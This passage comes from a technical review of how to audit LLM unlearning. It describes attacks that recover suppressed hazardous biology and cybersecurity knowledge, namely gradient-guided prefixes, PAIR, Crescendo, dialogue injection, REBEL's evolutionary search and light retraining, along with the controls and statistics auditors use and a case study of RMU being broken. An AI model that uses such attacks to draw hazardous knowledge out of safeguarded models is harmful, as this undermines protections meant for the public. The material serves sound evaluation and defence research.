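The score also depends on the scoring rule. With a prefix in place, the unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP biology when the most probable letter counted as its answer, but only 26.3% when the researchers scored the answer's text. They suspect that the prefix improves multiple-choice performance without revealing knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, since a prefix that only pushed the model towards one letter would leave it near 25%. To score well above that, the model must have some information about which option is right. The 26.3% is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the text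 scoring in two ways. It is close to chance if the model chose among four answer texts, but a substantial success if the model wrote freely without seeing them.

### Training on some authors helps with others

Retraining can also raise scores on facts that the training data doesn't contain. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tests this with a multiple-choice version of TOFU, which has ten questions about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so its original training data can't have included the invented authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly.

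The researchers blame spurious correlations in TOFU. For example, an author's name may suggest a birthplace, and a model that has seen a few such cases can guess the rest. Another likely cause is that a small model may get better with practice at answering with a letter. The way the questions were split could matter too. The paper treats each question as concerning a different person, but there are ten questions per author, so splitting by question would put the same authors on both sides.

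Whatever the cause, only the unlearned model's lead over a never-trained control after the same retraining is evidence of recall.

The researchers also needed fewer examples to undo unlearning when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. An attempt that uses a different format may fail for that reason alone, so its failure is weak evidence of removal.

The researchers draw two principles from these results. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model. "Downstream task awareness" means that it should cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended writing as well as multiple choice. The researchers also ask auditors to publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add, though they acknowledge that counting bits is a rough way to set one.

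A control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge gives a better measure than a token count of how much information an attack prompt supplies. Suppose the control assigns the right answer a probability of 5% after the plain question and 40% after the attack prompt. The prompt has then supplied log₂(0.40/0.05), or 3 bits, towards that answer. This measures how much of the prompt's information a model can use, rather than how much the prompt could hold.

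### Clues written by an attacker model

Attacks in ordinary language are easier to check than gibberish ones because a reader can spot the clues in them. Diamant and colleagues intended to include one such attack, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in their benchmark WMDP++. Like the evolutionary search in the previous section, PAIR has an attacker model revise its prompts according to a judge's scores, and it often succeeds within 20 queries.

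In tests by Diamant and colleagues, the attacker sometimes gave the answer away. One question asked which of four substances is not a component of a common whooping-cough vaccine. The attacker introduced the question by saying that the vaccine does not contain lipopolysaccharide, one of the options. The researchers solved this by having the judge check whether the target was only repeating a fact from the prompt.

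The researchers couldn't solve a subtler version of this problem, in which the attacker's prompt hinted at the answer without naming it. Before a question about how a bacterium escapes immunity, the attacker wrote an introduction that described immune-escape changes in general terms, which made one option look more likely. They found the attack, PAIR, too unreliable and excluded it from the final benchmark.

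Excluding prompts that might give away the answer is reasonable, but an auditor could also keep them and try them on a control model that was never trained on the removed material. If a prompt helps the control, it contains a clue, but if it helps only the unlearned model, that is evidence of recall.

Two attacks that remained in WMDP++, Crescendo and DIA, also rely on an attacker model and need the same check. But clues probably aren't the main explanation for the most striking result, in which Crescendo raised the score of Zephyr with ELM from 26.6% to 54.1%. Solved questions from ordinary biology exams had raised it to 55.8%, and nobody wrote those with the test questions in mind.

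### When the attacker knows the answer

An attack can produce a false positive without any clues. An attacker who knows the right answer can keep asking until the model happens to give it. If m attempts at a four-option question are independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.75^m.

A model that guesses independently at random among four options has a 58% chance of answering correctly at least once in three attempts and a 76% chance in five. A model with no knowledge would therefore appear to leak about three quarters of the answers if the attacker had five attempts at each question and stopped at the first success.

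REBEL, the evolutionary search by Rybak and colleagues, can make thousands of attempts per question, and its attacker has the answer. If the tested model's guesses were independent across attempts, REBEL would succeed on almost every WMDP question against any model. Its success rates ranged from 31% to 93%, so the guesses can't have been independent. A model strongly biased toward option B will still choose B for most rewordings of a question.

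Repeated sampling shows the same thing. Taking a thousand samples raised SimNPO's score only from 22% to 26%. In one published example, this model gave the right letter a probability of 11%, so a thousand independent samples would almost certainly include it. The sampling must have been far less random than those probabilities suggest.

Solving the formula for m gives the number of independent guesses that a model with no knowledge would need to match each result.

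| Method | REBEL's success on WMDP | Equivalent independent guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 31% | 1.3 |
| SimNPO | 33% | 1.4 |
| NPO | 60% | 3.2 |
| IDKDPO | 69% | 4.1 |
| UNDIAL | 85% | 6.6 |
| IDKNLL | 93% | 9.2 |

For a model with no knowledge to reach even 93%, its answers to thousands of rewordings would only have to vary as much as nine independent guesses. The success rates alone can't rule out that the models were guessing, though the table doesn't show that they were.

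The attacker's instructions make it even harder to tell recall from re-teaching. The rule against putting the answer in the prompt applies only to TOFU. On WMDP questions, the attacker is instructed to add keywords unique to the correct answer when the target is undecided, and to write a scenario that makes a wrong option impossible when the target strongly prefers it. A student who had never studied biology would do better on questions rewritten this way.

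Some published prompts change the question. In one, the attacker replaced a general phrase about the worst effect with a specific biological mechanism, so the target model was no longer answering the benchmark's question. In another, the attacker added the words "definitively and without exception", which would make anyone more inclined to choose a cautious option.

TOFU prompts can contain clues too, despite the rule. One model declined to name an invented author's genre, which was Star Wars. The successful prompt asked which "universe" the author's magic enchants. Another question asked how an author identifies, and the hidden answer was that he is LGBTQ+. The successful prompt mentioned his identity and the challenges he faced within his community. The models may well have retained these facts, but a model never trained on data about these authors could also have given both answers eventually.

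Rybak and colleagues report no never-trained control for either benchmark, though one would be easy to make for TOFU. In the *Leak@k* tests, which used a different judge, the control reached 62% within 128 tries by luck alone. Until someone runs REBEL on a control, REBEL's TOFU success rates of 8% to 60% are best read as upper limits on how much the search recovered.

If no control is available, an auditor can mislead the attacker. The auditor picks a false answer to each question, tells the attacker it is true, and runs the search as usual. If the attacker obtains the false answers nearly as often as the true ones, the search is steering the model rather than recovering knowledge from it. The false answers have to be as plausible as the true ones, so Oslo would be a poor choice of false birthplace for an author named Al-Kuwaiti.

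### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid re-teaching through their choice of facts. They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that the developer had trained and unlearned the model in the same way. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years was the true one. In symbols,

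I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ is the weights after training, U is the unlearning process and Y is the right answer. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about the other. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

To test for removal, the auditor needs a set of mutually independent facts that the developer has tried to remove. The auditor randomly splits them into two groups, T and V. The attacker trains the unlearned model on T, and the auditor then tests it on V. If the facts are all still in the model but suppressed in a similar way, training on T may undo the suppression for V too. It can't teach the model the facts in V, because knowing the year Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. The attacker can therefore train on far more material than if the facts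 overlapped, since there is no risk of teaching the model the test answers.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, general exam questions from MMLU, a reduced version of WMDP, and the birth years of invented people. They put 628 facts in T and 157 in V. For MMLU, they placed whole subject areas in T or V to limit overlap. WMDP needed the most pruning, because some of its questions are near copies and others follow a shared template. Their filter kept 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They deliberately made it strict, and most of the questions it discarded did not overlap.

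The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B and covered three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on incorrect answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The settings considered reduced the model's accuracy on material it should keep by no more than 5%.

On the three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the base model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this recovery. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining recovered most of the historical dates.

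The base model's score after the same retraining is a fair ceiling, but the ratio to that ceiling doesn't correct for guessing. If the base model scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which would count as a 31% recovery. With the same ceiling, a reported 88% recovery would mean that the model had recovered about 83% of the accuracy above chance, which is still a clear failure of removal.

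The invented birthdays allowed two checks that would be impossible with real facts. One was a control, for which Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With only a few hundred test answers, picking the best of many training settings could produce a gap that large by chance, so T seems to have revealed little or nothing about V.

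They also built a model that was certain to contain the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget, compared with 82% on similar questions about other invented people. Retraining on T quickly brought accuracy on V back to 83%, so the attack can find hidden knowledge even when unlearning hides only some birthdays.

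The other three sets have no never-trained control. In the question about Juan Carlos, the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, and the right answer is neither the earliest nor the latest. If most of the questions followed this pattern, a model could learn from T to avoid the extremes and get 50% on V without knowing any dates. An auditor can check for such patterns by retraining and testing on the options without the questions.

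### The dispute over the birthdays

RMU still failed when Deeb and Roger ran the full test on the birthdays. After GradDiff or training on incorrect answers, however, retraining recovered less than 35% of the base model's accuracy. Guessing alone could account for 25% or more, so these two methods may have removed most of the information.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered most of the information after those two methods. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Once they replaced the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information. It is unclear why a few duplicates changed the result so much, since a second, conflicting birthday shouldn't help retraining recover the first.

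Deeb and Roger suspect that the difference comes from how the model learned the facts. It learned the birthdays in brief extra training, which may make only superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, TOFU and other benchmarks with planted facts will make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training. They note that this rests on a single dataset.

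Another possibility is that random facts are easier to remove, or harder to recover, than other facts. Nothing connects one invented birthday to another, so a model may store each one separately, where unlearning can remove it cleanly. Retraining on some birthdays also might not bring back others. But retraining recovered the exact years of historical events, which have little to do with one another either. It also recovered random birthdays from the model built to hide them, so the lack of connections can't always prevent recovery.

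To help settle the matter, researchers could mix invented facts into a model's original training and then try to remove them. If the invented facts proved as hard to remove as real ones, the cause would be the extra training, not the randomness.

By Deeb and Roger's definition, a gap in a model's knowledge still contains information about the true answers if it reveals them. Some might find a test based on this definition too strict, because even if a developer removed everything about a subject, the gap might have a recognizable shape that lets the model fill in the rest after training on a few facts. But when the facts in V are independent of those in T, training on T can't supply the answers for V, so they must come from information still in the model.

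A failure to recover V is less conclusive. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so exposing some would not expose the others. The attacker may also have trained badly. RepNoise was designed to resist retraining, but by searching widely over learning rates, Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model to the same accuracy they got from training the original model. The design also can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

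The same logic applies to prompts. Łucki and colleagues tested their prefix on questions they hadn't used to tune it. That is the best reason to believe the prefix elicited knowledge the model already had, even though the prefix itself could hold 1,500 bits of information.

### Controls to run

Never-trained controls are easy to make for invented facts but hard to find for biology, because nearly every capable model was trained on text about it. Sometimes an auditor can use a model released before the facts existed, as Phi-1.5 was for TOFU. The auditor can also keep the unlearned model and write new multiple-choice questions about invented organisms or events, picking the correct answers at random. Any success above chance on these questions must come from the attack.

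The control should resemble the unlearned model in size and general ability, because a control that guesses better would set the baseline too high. Even with a well-matched control, the comparison can mislead if unlearning has damaged the unlearned model's ability to guess. That model may then score no higher than the control while still holding some of the knowledge.

| Control | How to run it | How to read the result |
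|---|---|---|
| Never-trained model | Repeat the whole attack with the same budget and judge | Only success beyond this level is evidence of recall |
| Base model | Use the same prompts or retraining | A similar gain points to clues or better test-taking |
| False target answers | Tell the attacker that a plausible wrong answer is right | Frequent success means that the search can steer the model to answers it never learned |
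| Separate facts | Develop the attack on some facts and score it on independent ones | Success can't come from answers the attacker used |
| Options alone | Remove the question and leave the choices | Accuracy above chance means that the options give answers away |
| Clue check | Ask someone who doesn't know the subject to answer from the prompt | If they do better than with the plain question, discard the prompt |
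| Repeat of each winning prompt | Ask again several times with fresh random choices | An answer that appears once and never returns was probably luck |
| Model with hidden knowledge | Attack a model known to have the facts and conceal them | If the attack fails here, its failure on the unlearned model means little |

An auditor with time for only one of these controls should repeat the attack on a model that was never trained on the removed material, because that model's score reflects the combined effect of luck, clues and practice. If the score is high, the other controls help identify which of the three is responsible.

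## Putting the tests together and scoring them

An auditor who runs ten attacks with their controls may find that one attack recovers nothing while another recovers most of the answers, and that the unlearned model has become worse at unrelated tasks. The auditor therefore needs an audit battery (a fixed set of attacks varied enough to find different weaknesses) and a rule for turning the results into a score.

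### The first broad battery

Lynch and colleagues put together the first broad battery of tests in early 2024. They surveyed 17 earlier works on removing knowledge from language models. Most had checked only that the model did badly on the forget set and well on other material, and none had tried jailbreaks or other languages. Lynch and colleagues then ran eight tests on WHP, the model Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter.

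| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity fell sharply for both models, with WHP still below the original |
| Jailbreaks | Added one of two jailbreak prompts | WHP's Familiarity rose modestly |
| Context | Supplied the first lines of the first book or a summary of the series | WHP's Familiarity rose, and the gap to the original narrowed |
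| Retraining | Trained on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | With 8,000 sentences, WHP came close to the original model's usual score |
| Trivia | Asked short-answer and two-option questions | WHP did about as well as the original |
| Probes | Looked for the answers in the activations | Equal accuracy on easy questions, a small gap on hard ones |
| Simple instruction | Told the original model to act as if it didn't know the books | Its Familiarity fell, but not to WHP's level |
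| Related topics | Measured Familiarity with five neighbouring subjects | WHP scored lower on four of them |

The first six tests measure robustness. The last two measure what Lynch and colleagues call competitiveness, meaning whether unlearning achieves more than a one-line instruction and how much other knowledge the model loses.

GPT-4 grades each continuation from 0 to 3 for Familiarity. A detail unique to the books earns a 3 and counts as one point, a typical theme such as wizards earns a 2 and counts as 0.2, and anything less counts as 0. WHP averaged about 0.09, 77% below the original model. Eldan and Russinovich had reported a fall of 98%, so the result probably depends a good deal on the prompts and the judge.

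Some of the robustness tests are weaker than they look. The original model did poorly in Spanish and Russian, so tests in those languages could detect little surviving knowledge. The longer summary names Dumbledore and explains the word "Muggles". If GPT-4 saw only the original prompt and not the summary, WHP could have earned points by repeating those names. Retraining on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the whole series, re-teaches the model the material.

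The trivia result is the most damaging, but it conflicts with *Soft Prompt Threats*, in which WHP did far worse than the original on trivia. That study required answers to contain a particular keyword, and WHP's training discourages the use of such keywords. Lynch and colleagues instead had GPT-4 judge the short answers. In their two-option questions, the model only had to pick A or B, so it could answer correctly without using any vocabulary from the books.

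Lynch and colleagues used a supervised probe and an unsupervised one. The unsupervised probe looks for a direction in the activations that separates a statement from its opposite. It needs labels only to decide which end means "true", so it is less likely to learn the answers from the auditor. On easy questions, it also did about equally well on both models, though its accuracy on WHP varied widely between layers. On hard questions, it barely matched the models' own answers.

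The model lost knowledge of related topics, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Each topic had only 45 to 50 prompts, so small drops could be due to chance. A publisher might also want the model to forget the films, not just the books.

Lynch and colleagues reported the eight results separately, and averaging them would make little sense. Under a worst-case standard, the trivia test alone is enough to reject the claim that WHP lost its knowledge of the books, even though the test used only a different kind of question and not an attack.

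More recent batteries test for other weaknesses. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, added questions that require a model to combine several facts, as well as attacks such as light retraining. They tested six unlearning methods on three models and found the methods vulnerable to both.

### One number from three attacks

In WMDP++, Diamant and colleagues reduce the jailbreak results to a single score, Max-JB, the highest accuracy that any of three attacks achieves. The first is the gradient-guided prefix search of Łucki and colleagues, which needs the weights of both the base and the unlearned model. The second, Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA), precedes the question with an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to cooperate. The third, Crescendo, leads up to the question over several turns and needs only text access.

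The versions of DIA and Crescendo in WMDP++ use a fixed dialogue and a prepared bank of turns for each subject, which makes hints about particular questions less likely.

The table gives the biology results for four of the five unlearning methods. The next section covers the fifth, RMU. The base models scored 69.1% (Llama-3-8B) and 65.9% (Zephyr-7B).

| Model and method | Plain question | Gradient-guided prefix | DIA | Crescendo |
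|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 45.8% | 54.1% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 27.8% | 33.5% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 28.4% | 29.6% |

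OrthoGrad and SimNPO have the highest scores under attack for Llama, although they look like two of the best methods on plain questions. Only the prefix worked against OrthoGrad on Llama, so OrthoGrad would have passed an audit limited to the two conversational attacks. Crescendo worked best against ELM on Zephyr, so an audit limited to the supposedly strongest attack would have understated the leak.

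Diamant and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the models are relatively safe from attackers without full access. Five of the sixteen DIA and Crescendo scores are exactly 24.67% or 24.74%, which suggests that the models repeated one answer letter, a problem that also undermined many of the solved-example tests. Once the prefix has been found, an attacker needs only text access to use it.

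### The recovery fraction

A score of 62.5% means little without knowing where the model started. The recovery fraction is the accuracy regained under attack divided by the accuracy that unlearning had removed:

(attacked − unlearned) / (base − unlearned).

For OrthoGrad on Llama, this is (62.5 − 27.4) / (69.1 − 27.4), or about 84%. A value of 0% means the attack regained nothing, and 100% means it undid the unlearning completely.

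The right ceiling is the base model's score under the same attack, as with solved examples, but Diamant and colleagues don't report those scores for their jailbreaks. The omission makes little difference here, because OrthoGrad's recovery fraction would still be 74% if the prefix had lifted base Llama to 75%.

Max-JB is flawed because it leaves out the score without an attack. That score belongs in the maximum, since an attacker can always ask the questions directly. SimNPO on Zephyr scores 45.6% without an attack but at most 41.4% with one. On the cybersecurity questions, it scores 34.0% without an attack and at most 33.5% with one.

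Max-JB also leaves out the solved-example tests in the same benchmark. For ELM on Zephyr, general biology examples produced a score of 55.8%, slightly higher than any jailbreak did. The next table shows the worst score across all the tests in WMDP++, including plain questions.

| Model and method | Worst score | Recovery fraction | Share of the base model's lead over guessing | Points lost on general exam |
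|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ELM | 49.1% | 44% | 55% | 6 |
| Llama, NPO | 54.2% | 62% | 66% | 11 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 60.1% | 79% | 80% | 23 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 62.5% | 84% | 85% | 6 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 55.8% | 74% | 75% | 6 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 51.7% | 65% | 65% | 16 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 0% | 50% | 11 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 47.4% | 47% | 55% | 6 |

SimNPO removed only about half of Zephyr's accuracy above guessing, but its recovery fraction is zero because the attacks regained none of that half. The fourth column also counts knowledge that was never removed, by dividing the worst score's lead over 25% by the base model's lead. An auditor should report both numbers, because the recovery fraction measures how easily an attack reverses the unlearning and the fourth column measures how much knowledge is still available.

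### How precise the scores are

Accuracy on a benchmark depends partly on which questions its developers happened to write. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For OrthoGrad's 62.5% on 1,273 questions, the standard error is 1.36 percentage points and the margin is about 2.7. The rise of 35 points from the plain score has a margin of 3.6 if the two scores are treated as independent, so chance can't explain it. The recovery fraction of 84% inherits error from all three scores in the formula, which gives it a range of roughly 76% to 92%.

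The recovery fraction becomes unreliable when unlearning removes little knowledge. On cybersecurity questions, NPO lowered Llama's score only from 44.4% to 36.2%, and the best attack raised it to 41.7%. The attack therefore recovered 67% of the lost score, but even with 1,987 questions, the uncertainty range for that figure runs from about a third to complete recovery.

Close rankings need more care. Under the worst attack on Llama, SimNPO scored 2.4 points lower than OrthoGrad. If the scores are independent, the margin on the difference is 3.8 points, so there is no clear winner. But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller's formula for paired results takes this into account:

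√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. With r at 0.5, the margin is 2.7 points, and with r at 0.7 it is 2.1, which would make SimNPO's lead significant. Nobody can tell which applies without the result for each question, so auditors should publish those results as well as the averages.

Averaging several answers per question can reduce the error further when a model's replies vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points for a model that gets half the questions right on a 164-question coding benchmark. Pairing the results and averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 1 and 2 points.

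Forty questions, a common size for TOFU tests, are too few for most comparisons, because the margin of error at 50% accuracy is about 15 points. The questions also cover only two authors, with 20 questions each, and a model that remembers one fact about an author may well remember others. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. With a correlation of just 0.1 between questions about the same author, the TOFU margin would grow to 26 points.

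*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on 40 such questions and reports that a single multi-turn exchange completely reversed SimNPO's unlearning. A test this small can detect an effect that large, but it can't distinguish a gap of 5 or 10 points between two methods from chance. Another of its attacks includes two true answers about the same author in the prompt, so a control model never trained on that author would be needed to rule out the possibility that the model inferred the answer from those clues.

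Taking the maximum score across attacks biases the result upward, because the top attack may have scored highest partly by chance. This is another reason to choose the attack using one set of questions and score it on another.

Sampling error of this kind matters only if the questions represent a larger body of knowledge, as WMDP's do. If the forget set is one patient's record and the audit covers every fact in it, there is no larger set to generalize to, and the only randomness left is in the model's answers.

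### Low recovery from a broken model

An attack can also fail because unlearning has badly damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* shows this with Llama-3.1-8B. After applying each of 11 unlearning methods, the researchers briefly retrained the model and measured how much WMDP accuracy came back.

| Methods | Accuracy regained (points) | Condition of the model before retraining |
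|---|---|---|
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 | Changed mainly around biology and cybersecurity |
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 | Badly damaged in general |
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 | Almost unchanged |

Gradient ascent ranks among the best methods on this attack because it damaged the model broadly. It cut accuracy by 55% on the forget set and by 57% on nearby subjects such as virology, and it made the model roughly a thousand times worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. ATU and the other two methods in its group regained nothing because they had barely removed anything.

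To separate these groups, the researchers measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each weight before and after unlearning, using text on the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects and general topics. In the damaged models, sensitivity on general text shifted by 11% to 15%, compared with at most 2.2% in the first group. Ordinary exams would have revealed the collapse too. The sensitivity results are harder to interpret on neighbouring subjects, where DPO caused a larger shift than on the forgotten subject but accuracy fell by only 6.6%. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that such internal changes predict damage a user would notice.

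The safe near-topic questions in WMDP++ are a more direct check. For both biology and cybersecurity, Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the hazardous questions into 25 categories and write four harmless questions for each. On the cybersecurity set, ELM lowered Llama's score from 97% to 38%, although its MMLU score fell by only six points. NPO kept 77%, but it had removed much less of the hazardous knowledge. With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to 10 points, so these tests can detect heavy damage but can't rank methods with similar scores.

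Unlearning methods are hard to compare when one forgets more and another preserves more. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) proposes blending each unlearned model's weights with the base model's until all the blends do equally well on material they should keep, then comparing how much they have forgotten. This is a fair way to choose between methods, but it is less suitable for auditing a particular model, because nobody will use the blended version.

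### Right letters without right reasons

A rise in multiple-choice accuracy may overstate how much useful knowledge an attack has recovered. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, which removed directions from the activations of unlearned Llama models, the written explanations supported only 40% of the newly correct answers for one model and 47% for another.

For questions that each model had answered correctly all along, the explanations supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. The recovered answers were about two thirds to three quarters as likely as these to have sound explanations, so it would be wrong to cut the recovered accuracy by more than half because of unsound explanations. The published percentages all fit samples of 30 answers, which would give each a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

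Lucky guesses account for some of the shortfall. Suppose a model answers each question either correctly from knowledge or by guessing evenly among four options. If it scores 54%, it answers about 39% of the questions from knowledge and guesses another 15% correctly. More than a quarter of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect good explanations for those.

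The same experiments show why an auditor should measure general ability after an attack as well as before it. Training a GradDiff model on school mathematics problems raised its WMDP score from 26% to 54% and its MMLU score from 25% to 55%. The training had mostly restored the model's general ability, and the WMDP gain can't be separated from that improvement.

Models can also answer some WMDP questions correctly through test-taking skill. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it did so for 39 of them even when the researchers left out the question.

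A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore score 42% by always picking the longest option. Scores in the 40s after an attack, such as ELM's 49.1% on Llama, are thus weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than their distance from the 25% expected from random guessing suggests. OrthoGrad's 62.5% is much harder to explain this way. It is safest to compare each score with that of a control that can use the same shortcuts.

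O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide materials for such a comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They made one subset of the biology questions that resists shortcuts and another in which the model completes a statement instead of choosing a letter. They also trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filtered models are close to a control never trained on the knowledge WMDP tests, which few other studies have. An auditor could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, attack the result, and run the same attack on a filtered model. This would test the method, but it couldn't replace an audit of a different model that a company plans to release.

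Auditors should score written answers as well as multiple-choice letters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends a table of leakage in each format, because the format can change which method looks better. The researchers searched for short prompts that made Zephyr produce the right answer, and they scored success in three ways. When the right letter only had to score higher than the other three letters, RMU and NPO both reduced success slightly. When it had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced success a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced success and NPO increased it.

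### A template for the report

An audit report should let another auditor repeat the tests and see what they did not cover. The right-hand column below shows the template filled in for OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B, using the biology results from WMDP++.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The knowledge at issue, the class of attacks, and the result that would count as failure | Hazardous biology; any prompt that does not supply the answer; no failure threshold set |
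| Access | What the attacker needs to prepare each attack and to use it | Prefix: weights of both models to find it, text to use it. DIA: control over earlier turns of the conversation. Crescendo: text |
| Attacks | Every attack tried, including failures | Gradient-guided prefix, DIA, Crescendo, and solved examples from three sources |
| Budget | Attempts per question, and computation spent on searching | One shared prefix; one conversation per question for each of the other two jailbreaks; search cost not stated |
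| Controls | Results of the same attacks on a never-trained model and on the base model | Never-trained model: none. Base model: solved examples only |
| Answer format | How the auditor turned output into an answer, and how many answers were unusable | Most probable of four letters; no written answers |
| Worst score | The maximum over all attacks and plain questions, with its margin, the recovery fraction and the plain score | 62.5% ± 2.7 with the prefix; recovery fraction 84%; plain score 27.4% |
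| Invalid tests | Attacks that broke the model's answers | DIA and Crescendo, both 24.7%, probably one repeated letter |
| Utility | General and near-topic scores beside the base model's | MMLU 53.8% (base 60.1%); safe near-topic questions 38% (base 100%) |

The missing controls are unlikely to change the verdict for OrthoGrad, because neither clues in the prefix nor the longest-option shortcut could easily explain a score of 62.5%. The controls could change the verdict for ELM on the same model, where the worst score was 49.1%.

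## A worked case: how RMU's robustness on WMDP was claimed and then broken

RMU came out in 2024 alongside the WMDP benchmark, and its developers publicly released a copy of Zephyr-7B treated with it. Li and colleagues reported that neither probes nor an automated prompt search could recover the hazardous knowledge. Before the end of the year, other researchers had recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy from that copy. In 2026, Diamant and colleagues attacked the same copy using a method with the same name as one of the successful attacks, and recovered very little.

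### The two-part loss

RMU works on the activations at one layer, ℓ, in the early part of the network. Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. For a hazardous text with L tokens, the forget loss is

(1/L) Σₜ ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²,

where h_new(t) is the list of activations for token t at layer ℓ in the model under training, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance. Making this loss small moves every token of every hazardous text towards the same point, c·u. The constant c sets the length of the target vector. Li and colleagues found that longer activations are hard for later layers to process. This is probably because each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so one large fixed vector leaves little room for anything else.

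The retain loss has the same form, but it applies to harmless text and has a different target:

(1/L) Σₜ ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²,

where h_old(t) is what the base model computes for the same token. It penalizes any change to the model's handling of ordinary text. The total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, and a larger α protects general ability more strongly.

Both parts of the loss are computed on ordinary text, not on questions and answers. The hazardous biology text was scientific papers that the question writers had used, and the hazardous cybersecurity text came from GitHub. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected safe biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the harmless text was unlike the hazardous text, because similar text could reteach the model the unwanted material.

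As a result, the training includes nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect themselves from bacteria, its answer gradually became incoherent.

RMU changes weights only in layer ℓ and the two layers before it. Zephyr has 32 layers, so the other 29 keep their original weights and any facts stored in them.

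Published results come from different versions of the WMDP paper, which matters when comparing them. The first version has 4,157 questions and describes a method called CUT, which moved activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked by increasing the norm of the activations and that the novice direction contributed nothing. They replaced that direction with a random one, got the same performance and renamed the method RMU. This was an early hint that the method was masking the model's knowledge rather than making the model less expert.

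### The evidence for robustness

RMU lowered three models' scores on hazardous questions to just above the 25% expected from guessing and barely affected their general exam scores.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

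The three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr did much worse than RMU. With the best of them on biology, Zephyr still scored 43.8% on that subject, and its MMLU score fell by seven points. RMU also lowered Zephyr's accuracy on 122 biology questions that the researchers considered too sensitive to publish, so its effect was not limited to the public test.

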